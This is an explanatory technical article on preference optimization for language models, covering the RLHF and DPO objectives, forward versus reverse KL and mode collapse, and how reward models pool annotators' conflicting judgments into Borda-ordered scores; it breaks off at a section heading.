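# Does preference optimization average across modes or collapse onto one?

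## How models are trained on preferences, and what could happen to disagreement

After a language model learns to predict text, developers adjust it using judgments about which of two responses is better. This stage, called preference optimization, shapes much of what users notice about a chat assistant, such as its tone, the length of its answers and the requests it declines. The judgments come from paid annotators or other models. Annotators often disagree, but training still produces a single model.

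### From predicted text to a policy

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt $x$, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over responses $y$, written $\pi(y \mid x)$. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) treated this distribution as a *policy*, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that chooses actions, and the term is still used.

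Suppose a user asks a model to summarize an article. The model might give short summaries 50% of the time, medium ones 30% and long ones 20%, with each share spread over a huge number of wordings. Each request returns only one summary, so the user would have to ask many times, perhaps a hundred, to see these shares. Preference training can change the shares or eliminate some of them.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. People write good responses to a set of prompts, and training raises the probability that the model gives to them:

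$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

SFT maximizes the average logarithm of the probability the model gives each demonstration. The logarithm falls steeply as a probability nears zero, so a model that almost never writes long summaries does badly on data that contain some. Maximizing this average minimizes the forward KL divergence, KL(data ‖ model), which grows when the model gives low probability to something the data contain. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) derives this equivalence for pretraining, whose objective has the same form. The SFT model normally becomes the *reference model*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, from which preference training starts.

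### From comparisons to a reward

In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent fine-grained scores, and that comparisons, which are easier to make, were almost as useful. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used comparisons to train OpenAI's InstructGPT. About 40 hired contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt, and a ranking of nine gives 36 pairs. For each pair, the loss includes the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, but not who judged the pair or how strong their preference was.

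To get numbers out of pairs, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model. Every response has a reward $r(x,y)$, and the chance that a judge prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, a lead of 3 gives 95%. The *reward model* is a neural network, often a copy of the SFT model with a new final layer that puts out a single number. Training fits it by minimizing

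$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The loss shrinks as the network scores the preferred response further above the rejected one. If judges split 73 to 27 on a pair, the score gap that best fits that pair alone is about 1. If they split evenly, the best-fitting gap is 0, whether every judge was indifferent or half strongly preferred each response.

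### The RLHF objective and DPO

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains the policy to score well on the fitted reward, minus a charge for moving away from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The KL term is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. The penalty for a response that the policy gives ten times as often as the reference model is therefore about $2.3\beta$ in units of reward. Because the average is over the policy's responses, this is the reverse KL, the opposite direction from the one in SFT. Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty to encourage varied output, to keep the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable, and, in their style tasks, to keep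 the continuations coherent and on topic.

A smaller penalty weight $\beta$ ties the trained model less tightly to the reference model and allows stronger optimization. Some papers use the inverse convention. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) puts $\beta^{-1}$ in front of the KL term, so a $\beta$ of 10 in its formulas is 0.1 in the one above, and a large $\beta$ means a weak penalty. Comparing results across papers therefore requires checking which convention each one uses.

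RLHF is cumbersome. In the usual setup it keeps four networks in memory at once, as Wang and colleagues count them. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to drop the separate reward model. The RLHF objective has an exact maximizer, the *regularized optimum*, and they turned its formula round so that it gives the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Putting the expression into the reward model's loss gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

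$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,(h_w - h_l)\big)\Big], \qquad h_w = \log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}, \quad h_l = \log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}$$

The loss is the same as before, with a scaled log-ratio replacing the reward. If $\beta = 0.1$ and training has doubled the probability of the preferred response and halved that of the rejected one, relative to the reference model, the policy implies that a judge would choose the preferred response about 53% of the time. Further steps increase the preferred response's probability relative to the rejected one's, most strongly on pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order.

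Recent pipelines use such methods as one stage among several. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes an open model trained with SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check, such as one on the answer to a mathematics problem, supplies the reward. Some of the DPO pairs don't record human preferences, so they contain no human disagreement for training to preserve or lose. According to *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), 125,000 of the Olmo 3 pairs were labelled by a heuristic that treats a response from the larger model Qwen3-32B as preferred and one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B as rejected.

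### How often judges disagree

Human judges often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, even after training and detailed instructions. When Ziegler and colleagues tried the task themselves, picking the best of four texts, they agreed about 60% of the time, where random guessing would give 25%. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowdworkers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of the comparisons.

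Raw rates like these include mistakes and near-ties as well as real conflict. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) excluded cases where annotators reported only ties or slight preferences, and the remaining conflicts still made up 24% of the examples in one of its two datasets.

Some disagreement is error, in which case the same person might answer differently tomorrow. The rest reflects *heterogeneous preferences*, which are lasting differences in what people want. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) models these by giving each type of user its own reward function. Separating error from preference in real data is hard because it takes several judgments of the same item and a record of who made them. Two of the four datasets Jha tried could not be used even to compare groups of annotators. MultiPref did allow that comparison, and it has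 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those items. With only two people in each group, some of those reversals must be luck, but treating them all as noise in a training set probably discards real differences in preference.

### Modes of response and groups of opinion

A *mode* is a distinct cluster of responses (an answer, a style, a stance) that has substantial probability or high reward. Two paraphrases of one summary belong to the same mode, while a one-line summary and a full-page summary belong to different modes. People also use "mode" for clusters of opinion among those who judge the responses, such as a population split in half. "Opinion group" is a safer name for these, because the two kinds of cluster need not match. For example, the same people may like a dozen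 different jokes about coffee equally well, which makes a dozen modes and one opinion group.

A model can lose modes in that situation even when its judges all agree. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes one way this can happen. People tend to like text that feels familiar. If all the judges share that taste, the most conventional coffee joke gets a slightly higher reward than equally good rivals, and optimization enlarges that lead. To test for this bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of responses with equal correctness ratings from the HelpSteer dataset. Helpfulness ratings rose with the probability that a base model (one without post-training) gave to the text. Part of the effect could be sound judgment, since equally correct responses can differ in quality and familiar prose may also be clearer, but the rarer jokes lose probability either way.

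RLVR doesn't use judges, but modes still disappear. In *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026) built problems with several correct solutions, such as colouring a graph, along with checkers that identify which solution a model has found. Every correct solution earns the same reward. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, with three algorithms on five kinds of problem, and the variety among its correct answers fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. On the Python problems, the model solved 73 of 128 test prompts in more than one way before training, and as few as 22 afterwards. They attribute this to a feedback loop in which a solution that the model produces slightly more often early on is reinforced more, which makes the model produce it even more often.

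Narrow output therefore does not prove that a majority's preferences have overridden a minority's. Proving that requires data on what the judges preferred.

### Three possible outcomes

Shirali and colleagues offer an example in which the wants are explicit. Three groups of readers attach these rewards to summaries of different lengths:

| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
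| B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Group A strongly prefers long summaries, group B strongly prefers short ones, and group C mildly prefers medium ones. The groups in the original example are equal in size, so none is a majority. Suppose for now that A makes up 60% of readers, B 30% and C 10%.

Training might produce a *proportional spread*, in which each view appears about as often as people hold it, so 60% of the model's summaries are long, 30% are short and 10% are medium. It might instead produce the *compromise outcome*, in which the model writes medium summaries nearly every time. Only one reader in ten ranks that length first, though nobody ranks it last. Training could also lead to *majority capture*, in which the model writes long summaries nearly every time and 40% of readers get a length that is worth nothing to them.

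Compromise and capture both involve *mode collapse*, in which a model's responses concentrate on one or a few of the available and acceptable modes. Telling them apart requires identifying which mode remains and who wanted it, not just counting distinct responses.

Proportional spread is not always desirable, even if it may sound fair. It does little harm when the question is how long a summary should be, but it would be absurd for a medical fact. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of misconceptions that half of all people believe, which a model should know about but not assert in half of its answers. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), which calls the proportional ideal distributional pluralism, notes the same difficulty with harmful opinions that are common. Proportional spread also requires choosing a reference population, which could be a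 whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026), a review, calls for making that choice explicit.

### What "averaging" can mean

Claims that preference training "averages" people's views are hard to assess because the word covers three different operations.

One possibility is to average people's scores. Sorensen and colleagues mean something like this when they write that RLHF fits models to the "average" human preference. If the three groups are again equal in size, short and long summaries each have an average reward of 4/3, and medium ones have an average of 1. If the reference model gives all three lengths equal probability, the policy that maximizes average reward minus the KL penalty writes short and long summaries equally often and medium ones less often. This example takes the average scores as known and leaves open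 whether they can be recovered from ordinary comparison data.

Averaging can also mean mixing across samples, so that the model writes a long summary for one request and a short one for the next. Each response fully matches someone's preference, and the mix appears only across responses. Proportional spread is this kind of averaging.

Finally, a model can give everybody one response that lies between two views, such as the medium summary. It can also give everybody one response that contains several views, such as a one-line summary followed by a detailed one. This may satisfy both A and B when the medium summary satisfies neither. Sorensen and colleagues count a single response that synthesizes all the reasonable answers as a form of "Overton pluralism".

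So a model can average in one sense but not in another, and critics using different senses can see the same training run as a fair compromise or as collapse. The question is which of the three outcomes preference training produces, and whether the method, the strength of the penalty, the data or the make-up of the population decides it. Rafailov and colleagues credited the KL penalty with preventing "mode-collapse to single high-reward answers". But GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when the penalty is weak, the optimal solution to the objective commonly puts nearly all the probability on one high-reward region, so an algorithm that optimizes the objective perfectly will then collapse.

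## Forward and reverse KL: when fitting averages and when it picks one peak

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes a forward KL divergence, while the penalty in RLHF is a reverse KL divergence. A common rule of thumb is that a model trained on forward KL covers every mode of its target, while one trained on reverse KL concentrates on a single mode and drops the others. This rule depends on a condition that the textbook example assumes and that large language models only partly meet, so the direction of the divergence is a weaker guide to whether a model averages across modes or collapses onto one than the rule suggests.

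### The two formulas

Let $p$ be the target distribution and $q$ the model's. The two divergences are

$$\text{forward: } \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)} \qquad\qquad \text{reverse: } \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_y q(y)\log\frac{q(y)}{p(y)}$$

Both are zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. They differ in which distribution weights the terms.

The forward KL weights each response by $p(y)$, its probability under the target. When the target often produces a response, that response's term grows without limit as $q(y)$ approaches zero, because the ratio grows while the weight stays substantial. Responses that the target never produces have zero weight, so they increase the divergence only indirectly, by taking up probability that the target's own responses need.

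The reverse KL weights each response by $q(y)$, so a response that the model never gives adds nothing to the sum, however common it is in the target. A response adds a lot when the model gives it often but it is very rare in the target.

Suppose the target writes short summaries 49.5% of the time, long ones 49.5% and medium ones 1%. Here are the divergences (with natural logarithms, as throughout) for two flawed models:

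| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 98% short, 1% medium, 1% long | 1.59 | 0.63 |
| One third of each | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The forward KL is lower for the model that still writes summaries of both popular lengths, even though a third of its summaries are of a length that is rare in the target. The reverse KL is lower for the model that has almost stopped writing long summaries. A model that could produce any mix of lengths would do better than either, because matching the target brings both divergences to zero.

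### One bell curve, two peaks

The standard illustration uses a model without that freedom. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), an introduction to image-generating networks, fits a single bell curve to a target made of two. Suppose the target is an equal mixture of two bell curves with variance 1, centred at −3 and +3, and the model is one bell curve with an adjustable centre $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$.

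Minimizing the forward KL means maximizing the average log-density that the model gives to the target's samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_p[\log q(x)] = -\frac{\mathbb{E}_p\big[(x-\mu)^2\big]}{2\sigma^2}-\tfrac{1}{2}\log(2\pi\sigma^2)$$

The best fit has the target's mean, 0, and its variance, 10. Of that variance, 1 comes from the spread within each of the target's curves and 9 from the distance between their centres and 0. The fitted curve therefore peaks at 0, where the target's density is almost zero and the model's is about 28 times as high. A quarter of the model's samples fall between −1 and 1, compared with about 2% of the target's.

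The reverse KL is lowest when the model is centered almost exactly on one of the two peaks. Around +3 the left-hand curve contributes almost nothing, so the target's density there is half the model's, and the average log-ratio is about log 2, or 0.69. The reverse KL is the same at −3. Both are local minima, so the starting point determines which one training reaches.

| Single bell curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
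|---|---|---|
| Centre 0, variance 10 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Centre +3, variance 1 | 8.3 | 0.69 |

The forward KL is much lower for the broad curve than for the narrow one. The reverse KL is lower for the narrow curve, but by a much smaller margin. If the peaks were much closer together, a single broad curve would have the lower KL in both directions.

If the right-hand peak holds 60% of the target and the left-hand one 40%, reverse KL favours the right-hand peak. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, derives the reverse KL for a model that fits one peak of a mixture whose peaks do not overlap. Inside a peak with weight $w$, the target's density is $w$ times the peak's own density, so a model that matches the peak perfectly has a log-ratio of $-\log w$ everywhere, and its reverse KL is also $-\log w$. This is $-\log 0.6 = 0.51$ for the larger peak and $-\log 0.4 = 0.92$ for the smaller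 one. With weights of 51% and 49%, the larger peak would still give the lower value, but by only 0.04. Under forward KL, changing the weights to 60% and 40% only moves the centre of the broad curve from 0 to 0.6.

If the peaks were two groups of people, the forward fit would be a compromise that leans slightly towards the majority, and the best reverse fit would match only the majority. The best reverse fit can instead match the minority when the model cannot reproduce a peak's shape exactly. The divergence due to the imperfect fit is added to $-\log w$, so at 60/40 the minority's peak gives a lower total if its added divergence is smaller by more than 0.41. A training run that starts beside the smaller peak may also stay there.

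As Goodfellow points out, minimizing reverse KL favours covering as many modes as the model can hold. If the target has three equal peaks and the model has room for two, the reverse KL is log 1.5, or 0.41, when the model covers two peaks and log 3, or 1.10, when it covers one.

### The model must be too limited to match the target

A bell curve has two parameters, and no setting of them gives it two peaks. This limit causes every contrast in the example. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) calls such a model "under-powered", meaning that no setting of its parameters brings the divergence close to zero. When the model can match the target, both directions give the same best fit, as *Surprisal-Rényi Free Energy* (2026) notes, because each divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal.

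GX-Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of model on two-peaked targets in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (posted October 2025, presented at ICLR 2026). A single bell curve spread across both peaks under forward KL and settled on one under reverse KL, as the rule of thumb predicts. A categorical model, which has a separately adjustable probability for each possible output, reached both peaks under either divergence.

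Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, show that the gradients of forward and reverse KL are approximately equal close to the target. A model that can represent the target and starts near it therefore follows nearly the same training path under both. The choice between them matters when the model cannot match the target or starts far from it.

One test of this used a simplified language model that has to learn a next-token distribution for each of many contexts. With few contexts, the model could learn them all, and the choice between forward and reverse KL made almost no difference to its entropy, a measure of how widely a model spreads its probability. With more contexts than the model could fit, forward KL produced more entropy than the target had, and reverse KL produced less. When the task became harder still, reverse KL also produced too much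 entropy. So the rule that reverse KL seeks modes can fail even when the model is too limited to fit its target.

A model flexible enough to fit every peak can still miss one in training. Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro (2024), in *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference*, used reverse KL to train a mixture of two bell curves on a target of the same form, with one third of the weight on one peak and two thirds on the other. The model could fit the target perfectly, but in some runs one of its two curves lost all its weight. In others, where the weights were fixed at the correct values, both curves moved to the same peak. A more flexible neural model found both peaks when their centres were 2.5 units from the midpoint but lost one when they were 3.1 units away.

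This happens because training on reverse KL usually estimates the divergence from the model's own samples. Once the model stops sampling from a peak, those samples contain no evidence that the peak exists. In a simplified version of the problem with the weights fixed, Soletskyi and colleagues found that collapse is possible only above a critical separation, and that beyond it the outcome depends on the starting point. The categorical model is an easier case because the reverse KL has no false minimum where training can get stuck, as long as every output keeps some probability.

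Training can also lose modes under forward KL. Generative adversarial networks (GANs) are image generators that learn by competing against a second network. Goodfellow reports that GANs trained to minimize the forward KL still produced only a few modes, and he concludes that the training procedure was probably at fault.

### Why supervised fine-tuning does not produce a blend

Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL to the human demonstrations because that divergence splits into two parts:

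$$\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{demo}}\,\|\,\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log p_{\text{demo}}(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{demo}}}\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

The first part depends only on the data, so training cannot change it. The second part is the fine-tuning loss. Minimizing it requires only samples from the target, so a set of written demonstrations is enough. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical review, points out that minimizing the reverse KL would also require responses generated by the model.

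Suppose 60% of demonstrators write short summaries, 40% write long ones and nobody writes medium ones. The loss is lowest when the model writes short summaries 60% of the time and long ones 40%. If it wrote medium summaries 20% of the time and kept the same ratio of short to long, the loss would rise by 0.22. A sufficiently flexible model fitted to two groups therefore gives each group's answer in proportion to its share of the demonstrations, and doesn't write a blend unless the demonstrators did. This proportional spread arises without any special effort to preserve disagreement.

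The bell curve produces a blend because it cannot put probability on −3 and +3 without also covering the space between them. A text model can have the same defect. *Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2017) describes a translation system that chooses all the words of a sentence at once, each independently of the others. Correct German translations of "Thank you" include "Danke schön" and "Vielen Dank". If the training data contain only these two, equally often, the best forward-KL fit gives each word a 50% chance in its position. Half of the output is then "Danke Dank" or "Vielen schön", neither of which is in the training data. Under reverse KL, the best fit produces one of the correct phrases every time, with a divergence of log 2, the same as with the bell curves.

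Chat models avoid this problem because they normally choose each token based on the earlier ones. The model can give "Danke" and "Vielen" a 50% probability each, and once it samples one, the next word is nearly certain. *Selective Knowledge Distillation for Non-Autoregressive Neural Machine Translation* (2023) uses this to explain why such models easily learn several different translations of one sentence. The same mechanism can keep a model from mixing two camps' answers, since the opening words of a response often determine which camp's answer follows.

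### How flexible large language models are

A model can predict individual tokens well and still produce its answers in the wrong proportions. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. The researchers sampled many answers to each question, used another language model to group them by meaning, and compared the share of the most common answer with how often that answer was correct. For base models giving short answers, the two matched well. When 70% of the samples agreed, for example, the answer was right about 70% of the time.

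Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the match to the training loss. If a model gave its most common answer 70% of the time but that answer was right only 60% of the time, the model could lower its loss by making the answer less likely, and training should find such a simple improvement. This requires the model to anticipate its answer before it starts writing, and the match broke down when models reasoned at length first. It also broke down after instruction tuning with reinforcement learning. The experiment shows that ordinary next-token training can produce sensible probabilities over the meanings of answers. But it measured correctness averaged over many factual and mathematical questions, so it doesn't prove that a model reproduces a 60/40 split of opinion on any one prompt.

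The errors that remain after such training tend to make models too spread out. Zucchet and Linderman prove that when a model with a standard output layer has converged under forward KL, its average entropy equals the target's entropy plus the remaining divergence:

$$\bar H(\text{model})=\bar H(\text{target})+\mathrm{KL}(\text{target}\,\|\,\text{model})$$

The right-hand side is also the model's average training loss, so the result can be tested without knowing the true distribution of text. In the OLMo 2 family of open models, entropy and loss matched closely on the data each model was last trained on, after both pretraining and supervised fine-tuning. On average, then, these models assign some probability to text outside the data rather than being overconfident about the most likely tokens. Fine-tuning still lowered their entropy because the fine-tuning data were less varied than the pretraining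 data. A model that fits its data faithfully will also have a narrow distribution if nearly all the demonstrators write in one style.

The architecture also limits which distributions a language model can express. The model compresses the context into a list of numbers, the hidden state, and scores each possible next token by comparing that list with a fixed list for the token. *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved that if these lists are too short for the variety of the language, the model cannot express the correct next-token distribution for at least one context.

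*Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks* (2023) describes how this can rule out some combinations of peaks. The lists for "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" form roughly a parallelogram. If the parallelogram were exact, the scores of "king" and "woman" would always have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man". A model that made "king" and "woman" equally likely could then never give the pair more than half of the probability, because at least one of the other two words would score as high. Real lists fit this pattern only roughly, and the limit applies to a single choice of token. Two camps' answers usually differ in many places, so the model has other chances to separate them.

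Experiments with language models suggest that the direction of the divergence still matters in practice. Much of the evidence comes from distillation, in which a smaller "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that the two divergences share an optimum only if the student has enough capacity and training finds the exact optimum, and that neither condition usually holds in distillation. Zucchet and Linderman trained a student with 0.6 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using three different teachers. With each teacher, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization* (2023), Go, Korbak and colleagues found that increasing model size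 alone did not remove such differences. The ranking of the divergences stayed the same when they scaled GPT-2 from 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters, though even the larger model is small by current standards.

In the most direct test on a larger model, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025, *Whatever Remains Must Be True*) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Their target was the starting model's distribution with the incorrect proofs removed, so every correct proof kept its probability relative to the others. They held this target fixed and varied the divergence between forward and reverse KL. Near reverse KL, single attempts succeeded most often, but the trained model failed in all 256 attempts on many hard problems that the starting model could sometimes solve. With a setting nearer forward KL, the model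 lost only three problems in this way and solved more problems within 256 attempts than with any other method they tried, although single attempts succeeded less often.

The target contained all the correct proofs in every run, so it cannot explain the losses. Kruszewski and colleagues offer two explanations. The model may be unable to match the target exactly, in which case each divergence has a different best fit. Or the model may be flexible enough, but the divergences may lead training along different paths that had not converged after 200 steps. To distinguish these explanations, they suggest starting near forward KL and moving gradually towards reverse KL, an experiment they left for future work. If the final model kept more variety than one trained near reverse KL from the start, the training path would be at least partly responsible.

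A policy left with only one mode after preference training could therefore have lost the others in two ways. Training may have failed to fit a target with several peaks, or the target itself may have had only one. In RLHF, the target depends on the reward, the reference model and β. If it has only one peak, a more flexible model would only fit that peak more closely.

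## How conflicting judgments are pooled into one score

The peaks of an RLHF target distribution depend partly on the reward model, which is trained on comparisons with no record of who made them. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information "hidden context". For each pair of responses, the reward model can learn at most what share of people preferred one to the other, and it has to turn those shares into one score per response.

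Often no set of numbers reproduces all the shares. Shirali and colleagues prove that when two groups of judges each follow a Bradley-Terry model with their own rewards, the pooled shares need not fit any single Bradley-Terry model. In that case, the fitted model will be wrong about some pairs even with enough data to know every share exactly. Fitting the model means trading an error on one pair against an error on another, and the way it does this amounts to a voting rule.

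### The Borda theorem

The rule is close to one named after Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed it in the 18th century. The Borda score of a response is the probability that a randomly drawn person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative:

$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\big]$$

Here $P(y\succ z)$ is the share of people who prefer $y$ to $z$, and $D$ is the distribution from which the responses for comparison come. Ties count as half. The theorem concerns an idealized reward model that knows every share and can give each response any reward, independently of the others. For one prompt, its loss is

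$$\mathcal{L}(r)=-\,\mathbb{E}_{y,z\sim D}\big[P(y\succ z)\,\log\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\big]$$

The proof, which Halpern and colleagues give in a short form, starts from the slope of this loss. Consider what happens to $r(y)$ when the model compares $y$ with $z$. The people who prefer $y$ push its reward up with force $P(y\succ z)\,(1-\sigma)$, and those who prefer $z$ push it down with force $(1-P(y\succ z))\,\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the share that the model currently predicts for $y$. The net force is $P(y\succ z)-\sigma$. At the minimum these forces cancel on average over the alternatives, so the best-fitting reward $r^*$ satisfies

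$$\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(z)\big)\big]=B(y)$$

The left side is the response's predicted win rate and the right side is its actual win rate. The function $f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D}[\sigma(t-r^*(z))]$ is the same for every response and rises with $t$. Since $f(r^*(y))=B(y)$, one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score.

Under the theorem, the rewards have the same order as the Borda scores but need not be proportional to them. The theorem also assumes that a best fit exists. If one response wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling as its reward grows, so no finite value is best. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle this case by adding a small penalty on large rewards, and prove that the rewards still follow the Borda order when all pairs are equally likely to be compared.

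The equation for the win rates is much older than RLHF. Halpern and colleagues trace it to Zermelo. Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it, as did Ford separately, and Daniels and Jech then restated it. All of them assumed that the shares came from a Bradley-Terry model. Anderson and colleagues stated the theorem in nearly its present form, and Siththaranjan and colleagues applied it to RLHF with judges who disagree.

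Shirali and colleagues extended the result to DPO. The same proof applies because DPO minimizes the same loss, with its scaled log-ratio as the reward. With unlimited data, the ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ ranks responses by Borda score. The ratio measures a response's probability relative to the reference model, so a response that the reference model almost never writes can have the highest Borda score and still be rare after training.

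### From the theorem to real reward models

A neural network cannot set every reward independently, so the theorem describes it only approximately. This restriction matters a great deal for very simple models. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that reward functions that are linear in their parameters cannot implement Borda's rule. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the theorem's prediction on an artificial problem with a single hidden variable. The learned scores closely matched the Borda scores and differed from the average utilities.

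They also trained reward models based on Llama-2-7B on labels that followed two conflicting standards, helpfulness and harmlessness. They tested the models on 187 jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safety training), each paired with one safe response and one harmful one. The model trained only on helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of cases, compared with 3.7% for the model trained only on harmlessness labels. The model trained on both fell between them, at 25.1%.

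In the experiment's original data, most prompts in the harmlessness half were attempts to elicit harm, so a reward model could use the prompt to predict which standard applied and score accordingly. To remove this clue, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel half of the data by the opposite standard. They needed this adjustment because rewards can preserve disagreement that varies with the prompt. The pooling problem arises when people disagree about the same prompt.

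### Why the majority's favourite can lose

*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot et al., 2025) illustrates the rule with five people choosing a colour. Two rank red first, then green, then blue. The other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue is the first choice of a majority, so it is also the Condorcet winner, the option that a majority prefers to each of the others in pairwise comparisons.

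Borda's rule counts wins over all pairs. Red beats green in all five rankings and beats blue in two, for a total of 7. Blue beats each of the others in three rankings, for a total of 6, and green gets 2. Red therefore gets the highest reward. Solving the equation for the win rates gives red a lead of about 0.31 over blue, and blue a lead of about 1.24 over green. These rewards imply the following predictions:

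| Comparison | Actual share | Share the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Red over blue | 40% | 58% |
| Red over green | 100% | 82% |
| Blue over green | 60% | 78% |

The fitted model gets the win rate wrong for every pair, and it even reverses the majority between red and blue. But each colour's overall win rate matches the data exactly. Red wins 70% of its comparisons with other colours, blue wins 60% and green wins 20%.

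If green is not an option, blue beats red by three to two and gets the higher reward, even though nobody's opinion of red or blue has changed and nobody wanted green. Maura-Rivero and colleagues checked both cases by training Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, on 2,048 simulated comparisons. The RLHF policy almost always answered red when there were three colours and blue when there were two. The experiment confirms the order that the theorem predicts, but how consistently the policy gives the top answer also depends on how strongly training optimizes the reward.

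Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda score is its percentile in each person's ranking, averaged over people. Red does so well because it is first or second for everyone, while two people put blue last. A response that some people love and others reject can therefore lose to one that nearly everyone finds tolerable. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests that models may feel like "the safe average" partly for this reason, and not only because of explicit safety training.

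The result also depends on where red's two supporters rank blue. If they ranked it above green, blue would win by 8 to 7. So if they really preferred blue to green, they could make red win by claiming the opposite. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators have this incentive in general, because Borda's rule is known to reward such misreporting.

Sometimes there is no majority favourite. Suppose one person ranks red, green, blue, another green, blue, red, and a third blue, red, green. Two of the three prefer red to green, two prefer green to blue, and two prefer blue to red, so the majority preferences form a cycle. The Borda scores are equal, so the ideal rewards are too. When Maura-Rivero and colleagues simulated this population, the RLHF policy still settled on one colour, green in the run they report. They attribute this to chance in training, which gives one colour a slightly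 higher reward. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) argues that such cycles make reward-based alignment statistically fragile, though how often they occur in real preference data is a separate question.

### The strength of a preference

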